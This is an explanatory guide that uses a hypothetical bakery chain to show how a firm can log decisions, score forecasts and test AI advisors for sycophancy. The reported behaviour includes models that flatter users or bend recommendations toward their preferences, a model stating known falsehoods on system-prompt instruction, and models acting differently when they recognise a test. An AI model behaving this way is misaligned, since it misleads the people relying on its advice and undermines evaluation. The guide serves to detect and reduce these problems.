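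The director should record the model's version, because its behaviour can change while the product's name stays the same, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The director should also note whether the model had access to memories of earlier conversations, because these can make it agree more with the user.

### Scoring the forecasts

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If the managers give many launches a 70% chance of success, about 70% of those launches should succeed. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as an average squared error:

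B = (1/n) × [(p<sub>1</sub> − o<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (p<sub>n</sub> − o<sub>n</sub>)²],

where n is the number of forecasts, p is a forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose the chain launches five products and three succeed. A manager who gave each a 90% chance has a squared error of 0.01 for each success and 0.81 for each failure, so the score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81)/5 = 0.33. A manager who gave each a 60% chance scores (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36)/5 = 0.24.

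The second manager was perfectly calibrated but could not tell the good launches from the bad ones, and scored barely better than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time. A third manager who gave the three successes an 80% chance and the two failures a 30% chance would score 0.06.

Five launches are too few to show that the first manager is overconfident. If each launch had a 90% chance of success, three or fewer would succeed about 8% of the time. The chance of twelve or fewer successes in twenty launches, the same proportion, would be about 1 in 2,400. Both calculations assume that launches succeed or fail independently, which they would not in a boom. Because the log contains a probability from before and after each consultation, the chain can also score the two sets separately to see whether forecasts improved after people talked to the AI, although it would need many entries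 to be sure.

Under the Brier score, a manager who believes the chance is 60% gets the best expected score by saying 60%, but a small change to the rule can remove this incentive to be honest. METR offered outside experts up to $50 or $100 to predict the result of its developer trial, and reduced the payment according to the squared error but never below zero. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this floor, experts would not necessarily earn the most by reporting their true beliefs. A firm could create the same problem by paying a bonus to everyone who scores below 0.20, because a manager narrowly missing the bonus may gain by making a few extreme forecasts.

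### Choosing what to log and who can read it

A firm that tries to log every decision will probably give up, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to log. The rule should not leave the choice to the people making the decisions. Developers in METR's study held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, and managers might similarly leave out the decisions they feel least sure about. The bakery chain could log every proposed lease and product launch, including those it rejects, whether or not anyone used AI. Rejected sites will have no sales figures, but the chain needs a record of them to see how often advice led a manager to drop a plan.

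If an entry takes twenty minutes and the chain logs ten possible sites and twenty launches a year, the entries will take ten hours of managers' time, plus the time needed to check the results. That is reasonable for leases that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it would be wasteful for choosing the colour of a paper bag. It makes sense to start with decisions that are expensive, recur often and have clear results within a year or two.

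People will learn to write cautious forecasts if senior managers can read every one and use it in appraisals, and careless ones if nobody reads them. A reasonable compromise is for someone outside the project to confirm that each entry is complete and then lock it until the review date. When several people share a decision, they should all record their views before reading anyone else's. Separate entries would reveal doubts like those that directors in Westphal and Bednar's study kept to themselves. The firm should also prevent its AI tools from searching the log, or an advisor could retrieve the director's opinion even when she leaves it out of the prompt.

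Candid records carry legal risks. In many countries a court can order a company to hand over relevant documents, and an entry estimating a 5% chance that a new oven will injure someone would be awkward evidence after an injury. Baron and Hershey mention malpractice and liability cases among the settings where people judge decisions after the fact, so outcome bias could make such an entry look worse than it was. The entry might also help the company if it showed that managers had weighed the risk sensibly. A firm should agree with its lawyers in advance on what goes into the log, how long to keep it and how to handle personal data, because destroying records once a lawsuit is likely can be an offence.

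The case for decision logs rests mainly on experiments about memory and judgment. Those experiments do not show that firms with logs perform better or that managers will keep filling them in.

### How logs fail

Vague targets are the easiest failure to spot. If the Riverside entry had said "establish a strong presence among commuters", the managers could call the shop a success at $400,000 in sales. One test is to ask two people separately whether a few imaginary results would meet the target. If they disagree, the target needs rewriting before the decision goes ahead.

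Entries that people write after the outcome is known are harder to detect, and they can be worse than no entries at all. In the study of Nixon's trips, many events took place that people had originally called very unlikely, but people later remembered calling almost none of them very unlikely. A log that managers fill in from memory would therefore make them look better calibrated than they were and hide their overconfidence. The log should record the time of each entry automatically and keep the original text when someone corrects it. Late entries can stay in the log with a label, but the firm should leave them out when it scores forecasts.

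The director might also let the AI model that advised her write the entry. The reasons and probability would probably look sensible, but the "view before consulting AI" would then come from the AI. The recorded views before and after the advice would almost always match, and the chain could wrongly conclude that the advice never influenced anyone. Using a different model would not solve this, because the field is meant to contain her own opinion. Software can safely copy the prompt, reply, model version and time into the log, so the director only has to write a few sentences and two probabilities herself.

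## Measuring how far the advisor agrees with its users

The bakery chain's decision log records that an AI advisor backed the Riverside station shop after the property director wrote "I'm keen on this one," but not whether the advisor would have backed the shop anyway. To find out, the chain can ask the advisor about the same site again and state the opposite preference. This test doesn't require sales figures, so the chain can measure how far the advisor agrees with its users long before it has enough results to judge the advice.

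### The support-gap test

Suppose the chain collects 40 proposals and writes each up with the rents, passenger counts and costs that a manager would normally include. Someone then prepares two versions of each, identical except for one sentence saying whether the user would like to go ahead or would rather not. Both versions end by asking for a recommendation for or against. The same person enters each version in a new conversation with memory switched off, so the advisor never sees the other one.

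If the advisor backs 34 of the 40 proposals when the user favours them and 14 when the user opposes them, then

support gap = 34/40 − 14/40 = 85% − 35% = 50 percentage points.

The support gap is how much more often an advisor backs a proposal when the user favours it than when the user opposes it. The facts were the same in both cases, so the user's preference changed the recommendation on at least 20 proposals.

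Forty proposals give only a rough estimate of the gap. If the advisor supported 21 of them only when the user was in favour, and one only when the user was against, the gap would be 50 points, with a margin of error of about 17. That is enough to show that the advisor has a problem, but not to rank it against another advisor with a gap of 60. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the chain should run each version several times.

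A version with no stated preference shows how much of the gap comes from the user's enthusiasm and how much from the user's opposition. If the advisor backs 20 of the 40 neutral versions, enthusiasm adds 14 approvals and opposition removes six. In a firm where people mostly consult the advisor about projects they already like, the extra approvals will do more damage than the lost ones.

The chain can also ask the advisor for sales forecasts. If the forecasts average $580,000 when the user is hopeful and $500,000 when the user is doubtful, the advisor shifts them by about $40,000 toward the user's view, assuming it shifts equally in both directions. Managers need this number to correct a slanted forecast.

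Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested six models in much the same way. They took 500 items each from collections of personal disputes, pairs of competing answers and debate questions, and added a sentence that nudged the model toward or away from one answer. They did not need to know which answers were correct. Their score is a ratio:

S = log<sub>10</sub>[(P<sub>+</sub> + τ)/(P<sub>−</sub> + τ)],

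where P<sub>+</sub> and P<sub>−</sub> are the shares of items on which the model gives that answer when nudged toward it and away from it, and τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. The bakery's advisor would score 0.39.

Ratios can exaggerate differences when one share is close to zero. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 under one emphatic wording, which implies that it gave the answer about 93% of the time when nudged toward it and never when nudged away. If it had given the answer once in 500 times when nudged away, the score would have been about 2.7. A firm will probably find the difference between the two shares more useful, because it corresponds to the number of recommendations that change.

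Some of the gap may be justified. A director who has chosen sites well for twenty years may like one for reasons she has not written down, and a good advisor would give her opinion some weight. The test sentence should therefore express a preference without claiming expertise. The gap can also be negative, and an advisor that opposes whatever the user wants is no better than one that supports it. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less likely to give an answer when nudged toward it.

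### Comparing agreement with quality

High agreement alone does not show that an advisor is sycophantic. Managers drop many of their worst ideas before writing them up, so an honest advisor in a well-run firm might back 34 proposals out of 40. A support gap of zero does not show that the advice is good either, because an advisor that approved everything would also have no gap. The chain needs a separate measure of which proposals deserve support.

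One way to get it is to plant flaws. A tester might enter a monthly rent as an annual one, count the same commuters twice, or set two targets that the shop could not meet together. Suppose that half of the 40 proposals are sound, half have a flaw that should stop them, and the advisor's recommendations divide like this:

| | Backed when the user is in favour | Backed when the user is against |
|---|---|---|
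| 20 sound proposals | 19 | 12 |
| 20 flawed proposals | 15 | 2 |

When the user favours a proposal, the advisor backs 95% of the sound ones and 75% of the flawed ones, so its support multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by only about 1.3. When the user opposes a proposal, the advisor's support multiplies those odds by 6. If the advisor refuses to back a proposal the user favours, the odds that it is flawed rise by a factor of 5. The exact figures are unreliable with so few proposals, but a sycophantic advisor's answer is generally more informative when it disagrees with the user than when it agrees.

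Planted flaws test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. The chain can test for subtler ones with old proposals whose results it knows, as long as the advisor cannot look up those results. It needs a fair number of these proposals, because a site's result does not always reflect how good the site was.

A count of approvals can miss large differences in how sycophantic the replies are. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 replies from Google's Gemini models to prompts that invited them to endorse false claims or bad conduct, or to agree that the user was brilliant. A verdict on whether the model had gone along with the request explained only 29% of the variation in how sycophantic the replies were. In the bakery's test, "go ahead, though the rent deserves another look" would count the same as unqualified enthusiasm. Scorers should also note whether the reply identified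 the flaw and whether the flaw affected the recommendation. They should not know which preference the user stated.

### Challenges and phrasing

An advisor that gives a correct answer may abandon it when the user objects. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tests this by having the user challenge the model for several rounds and recording after each round whether the answer has changed and whether it is still correct. The bakery chain could ask when a lease allows it to leave, then reply "I don't think that's right" and later "our lawyer says it's five years." If the advisor abandons a correct answer in one challenge out of ten, only 59% of its correct answers will remain after five challenges.

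Bhalla and Gligorić cite earlier work in which objections with a citation were the most effective, so at least one challenge should cite an invented report. In some conversations, the tester should instead quote the real lease to correct a wrong answer. An advisor that never changes its answer would pass the other challenges but fail this one.

How a manager phrases a request also affects the reply. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each question into ten statements of the same claim or its opposite. Some were plain statements, while others began with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced", or attributed the view to "the user". They put the questions and statements, 440 prompts in all, to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude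 Sonnet 4.5 ten times each, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among statements, sycophancy increased with the user's certainty and was higher for those worded "I believe" than for those worded "the user believes". Most scores were low, with a median of 1 out of 15.

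Part of the difference between questions and statements may come from the scoring. The graders looked for things such as excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, and a neutral question gives a model little to agree with. The result is just as useful to managers, since they can leave their opinions out of their prompts. However, the researchers used short artificial prompts unrelated to business and examined only the first reply.

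A firm can test whether the result applies to its own advisor by adding two versions of each proposal, "Should we open at Riverside?" and "We should open at Riverside." *SyPS* (2026) provides wording for stronger versions, including one where the user is completely sure and one where the user pleads for reassurance. Managers under pressure to defend a project may write more like these users than like a neutral tester.

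### How OpenAI mistook approval for quality

OpenAI had many ways to test its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it still released a sycophantic model. It explained what happened in a short statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer account on 2 May that describes the new reward for thumbs-up ratings.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users to compare their reactions with reactions to the existing version. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

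OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

A few testers were uneasy, but OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers and began the release on Thursday 24 April, completing it on Friday. By Sunday, early use had made it clear that something was wrong. That night the company tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

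OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. Its comparison with users could show whether they liked the replies, but not whether the replies were good. OpenAI had also used user ratings to help train the update, so the comparison partly tested the model on what its training had rewarded. Several of the changes had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, before their combined effect appeared.

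The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as reason to stop a release even when the numbers look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with an advisor that agrees with them too much.

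A firm that chooses an assistant by asking managers to rate it during a trial repeats OpenAI's comparison. It should also run the support-gap test during the trial, and decide beforehand how large a gap would stop the rollout. If a manager says the assistant seems a little too pleased with everything, the firm can add the conversation that prompted the remark to the test.

### Choosing which answers to check

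A firm also has to decide which of the advisor's everyday answers to verify. Checking the surprising ones first, as most people would, encourages sycophancy in Cheng and Reshidi's model of an AI company.

Suppose the director and the AI both first expect a new shop to take in $550,000, and the AI's evidence then lowers its estimate to $500,000. The company that provides the AI wants it to look as reliable as advertised. Answers further from the starting estimate look better informed, so the company can gain if the AI exaggerates and reports less than $500,000, though checks limit the exaggeration.

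If the user checks every answer with the same probability a, the company does best to multiply each departure from the starting figure by a factor k, which satisfies

1/k − (β<sub>L</sub>/β<sub>H</sub>)k = [aβ<sub>L</sub>/(1 − β<sub>H</sub>)](k − 1).

Here β<sub>L</sub> and β<sub>H</sub> are the AI's actual and advertised reliability, measured by how much weight it would give its own evidence, from 0 to 1. In the paper's illustration they are 0.3 and 0.97. The AI's estimate of $500,000 would then reach the director as follows:

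| Share of answers checked | k | Reported forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | $460,000 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | $490,000 |
| All | 1.06 | $497,000 |

Now suppose the director almost never checks answers close to her expectation and checks very surprising ones about a quarter of the time. The company gains by moving answers into the range she rarely checks. In the paper's example, the AI reports about 85% of its assessments as closer to the user's expectation than they are and exaggerates only the most surprising ones.

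Sycophancy also varies by subject. In the model, it fades when the AI has almost no information about a field and when the AI is nearly as reliable as advertised. A firm should therefore measure agreement separately for each subject, such as site selection or pricing.

No checking rule in the model makes complete honesty the AI company's best policy, and the paper does not show that any AI company designs its products this way. A chain of forty bakeries could not change a policy that a developer sets for all its customers. But the chain has a simpler reason to check some answers at random. Otherwise, it will never discover errors that match what it expected to hear.

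Suppose the advisor gives 100 answers in a year, 80 expected and 20 surprising, and the managers can check only 20 of them. If they check only the surprising answers, they will find none of the errors in the other 80. A random sample of 20 would include about 16 expected answers, and if one expected answer in ten is wrong, the managers would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one of those errors. They can still check a surprising answer before acting on it, but they should choose the random sample before anyone reads the answers.

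### What developers report

AI developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a qualification about "wet blanket" responses. But Sonnet 5 still adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's experiment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts that told it to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. This is obedience to whoever set up the tool rather than agreement with the person using it, but the same firm may do both. If the bakery's system prompt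 told the advisor to support the station strategy, the advisor might mislead managers whose own prompts were neutral.

In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported on sycophancy in ordinary use of Claude. An automatic classifier detected it in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier assessed each conversation separately, so it may have missed replies that seemed reasonable but would have reversed if the user had held the opposite view.

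Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A firm can reduce the problem by testing with proposals that look like its real ones, including untidy spreadsheets and irrelevant details.

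### Testing again after an update

A good result applies only to the version that the firm tested. Keough compared three generations of Gemini on the same 350 prompts, scoring sycophancy from 1 to 5. Without added instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Gemini 3.0 scored about the same as Gemini 2.0. A firm that tested Gemini 2.0 and then upgraded to 2.5 would have had a more sycophantic advisor without knowing it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no trend across 102 models, but an average like that can hide changes between versions of one company's products.

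Keough discloses weaknesses in the audit. One of the tested models was also the main judge, and the five human raters who checked its scores included Keough and three family members. But an outside model, DeepSeek V3, mostly agreed with the judge, and the rise in Gemini 2.5 was probably too large to be explained by small scoring errors.

A firm also can't safely rely on tests of a closely related model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that later stages of training can increase or decrease sycophancy. The paper identified the 20% of test items on which the finished Tülu-3 70B model gave way most under pressure. Results from the model's previous training stage picked out 90% of those items, but results from a sibling model built from the same base picked out only about half.

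The bakery chain should therefore repeat the test whenever the model, the system prompt or the memory settings change, and perhaps every few months in case a supplier makes an unannounced change. It should test the assistant exactly as managers use it. With 40 proposals and a margin of error of 17 points on each result, a change of less than about 24 points between tests could be due to chance. Quadrupling the proposals to 160 would roughly halve that threshold.

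To save time, the chain might retest only the proposals on which the advisor's answers shifted most last time. Some of those shifts will have been due to chance, so the gap would probably shrink on the second test even if the advisor had not changed. The chain can use these proposals as an early warning, but it needs the full set to measure improvement.

### Instructions that demand criticism

Studies disagree about how much it helps to tell an advisor not to be sycophantic. In Keough's audit, an instruction to put truth ahead of agreement and challenge false premises cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer instruction that took the model through several steps of reasoning cut it less, to 1.42. Bhalla and Gligorić found that a simple instruction had little effect on some models and increased sycophancy in others, and that it helped least when the user sounded most certain.

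The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. Many of Keough's prompts contained a false claim that the model could correct, while Bhalla and Gligorić tested the instruction on debate questions with no correct answer. Business proposals usually contain both checkable facts and matters of judgment, so a firm has to test an instruction on its own proposals.

Dubois and colleagues reduced sycophancy more by turning the user's statement into a question than by telling the model not to be sycophantic. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, replies to statements scored 1.13 with no remedy and 0.51 with the instruction. The score fell to 0.16 when the model first rewrote the statement as a question, and to −0.55 when a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. A firm could build this rewriting into its assistant so that managers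 would not have to remember to hide their opinions.

Bhalla and Gligorić instead gave models ten worked examples of how to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought most models' scores close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02 when users sounded certain. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the user, leaned further against them.

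Other instructions can make an advisor ignore facts it should use. One in *TRUTH DECAY* tells the model to be skeptical of information directly from the user, but in a firm the user is often the only source for the rent, the staffing problems or a rival's plans.

An instruction to criticize every proposal can also lower the advisor's support without making that support depend less on the user's opinion. If the bakery's advisor went from backing 34 favoured and 14 opposed proposals to backing 24 and 4, it would seem much tougher, but the support gap would still be 50 points. The chain should keep an instruction only if it narrows the gap and the advisor still backs sound proposals more often than flawed ones. A manager who writes "tear this plan apart" also reveals that they want criticism, so a sycophantic advisor may find fault with a good plan.

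## Reviewing outcomes without letting the advisor explain them

On 14 February 2028, the bakery chain's finance manager will compare the Riverside shop's first-year sales with the target in the decision log. Working out why the shop met or missed the target will take longer, and the property director may be tempted to ask the AI model that recommended the site. If she mentions roadworks outside a struggling shop, a sycophantic model will tend to give them as the cause. The managers can reduce this risk by consulting an AI only at the end of an after-action review, a structured discussion of what they expected, what happened, why, and what to change.

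### How the US Army replaced the lecture

The US Army developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) explains that umpires had previously decided the outcome of mock battles by weighing factors such as the size, speed and noise of the attacking force. The senior umpire then gave an often negative lecture. Soldiers resented the criticism and had reason to doubt it, because it rested largely on opinion.

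Army researchers started by improving the evidence. In a system introduced in 1973, each soldier wore a numbered helmet and carried a rifle with a telescope. A soldier "shot" an opponent by reading the number on the opponent's helmet, firing a blank and reporting the number to a controller. Both sides then had a record of who had shot whom and could discuss why.

In the review, the soldiers discuss what happened, why it happened and how the unit can improve, in that order. A trainer from outside the unit usually leads the discussion, asking questions and letting the soldiers reach their own conclusions. In Morrison and Meliza's invented example, the enemy destroys a tank platoon as it crosses open ground. The soldiers work out that a second platoon should have been covering the first but reached its position late. They can then look for better ways to coordinate covering fire with movement,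 which is more useful than being told that they lost.

Members of the opposing force also help to explain the result. A bakery chain can't invite its competitors to its review, but it can invite colleagues who argued against the decision. Much like the old umpire, an AI model that has heard only the property director's account is judging events it has a poor view of.

### What reviews achieve

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, found that reviews help. One of them, *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013), combined 46 samples from 31 studies. On average, people and teams that held reviews performed 0.67 standard deviations better than those in comparison conditions. Without three studies that had unusually large effects, the average was 0.54.

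Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the main result as a 25% improvement, but that number matches a change in rank. If performance follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations moves an average team from the 50th to about the 75th percentile of teams without reviews. That does not mean a firm's output, such as its sales, would rise by 25%.

Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect of 0.79. They counted a wider range of benefits, including confidence and knowledge as well as performance, so their figure does not show that reviews had become more effective.

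The tasks in these studies differ a good deal from choosing a bakery site. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis, 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations, and 28 were medical. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of Keiser and Arthur's work for child welfare agencies, gives examples such as resuscitating a simulated newborn, navigating on foot and running a production line. According to the summary, most of the rigorous studies took place in training. The six samples from real settings in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis had an average effect of 0.56, so the benefit does not seem limited to simulations.

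People in these tasks usually find out quickly how they did, and they can try again soon. The reviews in the 2013 analysis lasted about 18 minutes on average, and participants typically held three. The Riverside managers will wait over a year for one sales figure, and they may never open another shop in similar conditions. The studies also measured whether performance improved, but not whether people identified the right cause. Someone who draws the wrong lesson from a navigation exercise will probably find out when they get lost the next day, but the bakery managers could act on a wrong lesson for years.

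The average effect was also larger for subjective ratings of performance (1.07) than for objective measures (0.58). Many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random. The analysis included only two unpublished studies, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no sign that missing results had inflated the average.

By their definition, the participants in a review must work things out for themselves, discuss a specific event, aim to learn rather than to judge anyone, and use more than one source of information. Filling in a decision log therefore doesn't count as a review, and neither does listening to an AI model's explanation.

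### Successes and near misses

Organizations tend to hold reviews when something has gone wrong, but a chain that reviewed only its failures would never discover a misattributed success. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, give a further reason to review successes. In their study of Israeli soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises, some soldiers reviewed only their failures after each day's training, while others also reviewed their successes. The second group improved more. At the start, both groups had richer explanations for their failures than for their successes, which suggests that people don't think very hard about why something worked unless asked.

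The study compared existing groups of soldiers, which could have differed in other ways, and tested their skill at a repeated task. The results support reviewing successes but do not show how much a firm would gain from doing so.

Some successes are near misses, in which only luck prevented failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge managers who had made the same decisions with different results. Participants judged a manager whose project had narrowly escaped disaster about as favourably as one whose project had simply succeeded, and more favourably than one whose project had failed. People who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier choices than people who did not, because surviving the danger made it seem smaller.

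Suppose the bakery chain launches a new biscuit in all forty shops, and the evening before the launch a baker notices that the label doesn't mention hazelnuts. The chain reprints the labels overnight, and the biscuit meets its sales target. The chain will log the launch as a success. If the product manager gives an AI model only the sales figures and asks it to explain the success, the model will have no information about the label problem. The managers should therefore ask in every review how close they came to failing and what prevented it. If they avoided failure only because one baker happened to read the label, they need a better check, even if the biscuit sold well.

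### The order of a review

For decisions in which someone consulted an AI advisor, the managers could follow these steps:

1. Open the decision log and read out the forecast, the reasons and the target. Agree on what happened, using sales records and dates, before anyone discusses the cause.
2. Have each person write down the main cause without talking to the others, along with a fact that would show it to be wrong.
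3. List outside causes. Spend as long on this for a success as for a failure.
4. Ask what result would have changed the decision. If the managers can't think of one, the outcome had little to teach them.
5. Consult an AI model in a new conversation with memory switched off. Give it the figures, leave out the explanation that the group prefers, and ask what other causes could have produced them.

The log comes first to guard against hindsight bias. People write down the causes separately so that they don't all adopt the most senior person's opinion. The third step addresses the uneven excuses that made launching everywhere look better than a trial.

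The group consults the AI last so that members can see what the AI changed. Managers log their own view before consulting an AI for the same reason. The prompt should leave out the AI's original recommendation, in case the model favours explanations that make the recommendation look good.

To judge how far to trust the answer, the group can run a version of the support-gap test by suggesting the product as the cause in one new conversation and the market in another.

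The experiments described so far support some of these steps individually, but they do not test the whole sequence.

### A product that met its target

Suppose the chain starts selling a hot breakfast roll, with a target of $500,000 in first-year sales. According to the log, the product manager put the chance of meeting the target at 65% before consulting an AI advisor and at 75% afterwards. Her forecast assumed that breakfast sales in the region would grow by 3%. The rolls bring in $540,000, and she wants to launch a second hot product.

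Four people write down a cause before the discussion:

| Person | Main cause | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Our recipe is better than our rivals' | How many customers buy a second roll |
| Marketing manager | The launch discount attracted people | Sales after the discount ended |
| Shop manager | Regular customers switched from croissants | Croissant sales in shops with and without rolls |
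| Finance manager | Everyone sold more breakfasts | Regional trade figures |

The trade figures show that breakfast sales in the region grew by 15%. If sales of the rolls rose in proportion to the market, they would have been about $484,000 with growth of 3% ($540,000 × 1.03/1.15). The product met its target, but it would probably have missed it in the market the managers had planned for.

The shop manager's explanation turns out to matter more. Six shops received their ovens four months late, so the chain can compare shops with and without rolls over those months. Total breakfast sales, including rolls, grew by 16% in the 34 shops that had rolls and by 14% in the six that did not. An average shop had sold $150,000 of breakfast food the year before, so the extra two points would be worth about $3,000 a year. Each shop sells rolls at a rate of about $14,000 a year, so nearly four-fifths of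 that money probably came from people who would otherwise have bought something else there.

When the managers ask what result would have changed their minds, they realize they chose the wrong measure. They had written in the log that they would withdraw the rolls if sales fell below $25,000 a month, but they could not have told from roll sales whether the rolls were attracting new customers. For the next hot product, they decide to set a target for total breakfast sales and to start in four shops, so that they can compare those shops with the other 36.

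Then they give an AI model the figures and ask what else might explain them. It might suggest that the six late shops were unusual, for example because the installers left the smallest shops until last. The finance manager can check this by comparing them with other small shops. If the product manager had instead asked why the roll had done so well, her question would have encouraged the model to assume that the roll had done well.

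The managers may still be right to keep the rolls if a roll earns more profit than a croissant. With only six shops over four months, a difference of two points could also easily be chance. But without the review, the chain might have recorded the lesson that hot food brings in new customers, and bought more ovens because of it.

### Where disagreement can come from

A review needs someone who doubts the popular explanation. Many firms appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the group regardless of their own opinion. This is easy to arrange and gives a junior employee permission to criticize, but everyone knows the advocate is playing a part and may change sides after the meeting.

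In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Brown and Rogers compared such role-players with people who sincerely disagreed, and found that sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas from the rest of the group. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. These were short experiments with groups that had no history together, so they don't show what happens when the same dissenter annoys the same colleagues every month.

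A firm can use the decision log to find sincere dissenters. If five people recorded separate forecasts and one gave the breakfast roll a 35% chance, that person has a real disagreement to explain and should speak early in the review. If nobody disagreed at the time, the chain could invite a manager from another region who has no stake in the product or, failing that, assign someone to argue the opposing case.

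A second AI model is the cheapest option, and it does not have to work with the product manager afterwards. But a different model can share the first one's habits. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven set-ups of language models on a version of Wason's number puzzle. These models had to find the rule themselves, whereas the chatbots in Batista and Griffiths' experiment supplied examples to people. Each model saw three numbers that followed a hidden rule. It then guessed the rule, proposed another three numbers and learned whether they fitted, up to 45 times.

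All eleven models favoured tests that fitted their current guess. The most balanced model proposed about seven tests that contradicted its guess for every ten that fitted it, and the least balanced proposed between one and two. Models that tried more tests that contradicted their guess tended to find the rule more often, but this is a correlation, and some models found more rules without more balanced testing. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, although its share of tests that contradicted its guess fell sharply.

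Instructions helped some of the models. One instruction told the model to pick a property of its last example and try the opposite. Another told it to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and the rule for everything that did not fit. Among the six set-ups that reasoned at length, the average success rate rose from 42% to about 56% with these instructions. Among the other five, looking for opposites helped a little, and looking for two rules hurt slightly on average.

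The tested models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind current models. The hidden rules were mostly broad, which makes confirming tests less useful. The experiment also didn't measure sycophancy, because it involved no user with a preference. A model that ignored the product manager's opinion could still settle on its own first explanation and look for evidence to support it.

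For this reason, a request for a second opinion is probably too vague. The bakery managers could borrow the instruction about opposites, and ask the second model to name one feature of the roll's launch and find a comparable launch without it. The roll came out in a growing market and with a discount, so the comparison could be a similar product launched in a flat market, or one launched without a discount. The managers can check in their own records how those products did, which is useful even if the model's opinion is not. They should not show the second model the first one's explanation, because it may repeat that explanation and they may mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

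### Who should run the review

The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about facilitators. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an average effect of 0.75 for reviews with an impartial facilitator and 0.25 for those without, but only two samples had no facilitator. According to QIC-WD's summary, Keiser and Arthur's larger analysis found that teams did better when they led their own reviews, while individuals did better with an expert leading.

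The second result rests on more data, but largely from training, where a team seldom has money or a reputation at stake in the explanation. The product manager does have something at stake, because she wants approval for a second hot product. So it seems sensible for the people who made the decision to do most of the talking, as in the Army, and for someone from outside the project to open the log, collect the written causes and decide when the group has answered a question.

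Bank regulators have a principle for choosing that person. They expect "effective challenge" to the statistical models that banks use to estimate such things as credit losses. The challengers need enough expertise to criticize the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get something changed. The principle is often quoted from SR 11-7, guidance dating from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced SR 11-7 and kept the principle.

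All three conditions matter at the bakery chain. A new analyst may be independent and understand the figures, but lack the standing to stop a second launch. The chief executive has the standing, but may have approved the first launch. The finance manager probably comes closest to meeting all three, provided her bonus does not depend on breakfast sales. An AI model may have the expertise, but it has no standing, so a person has to take up its objection and insist on an answer.

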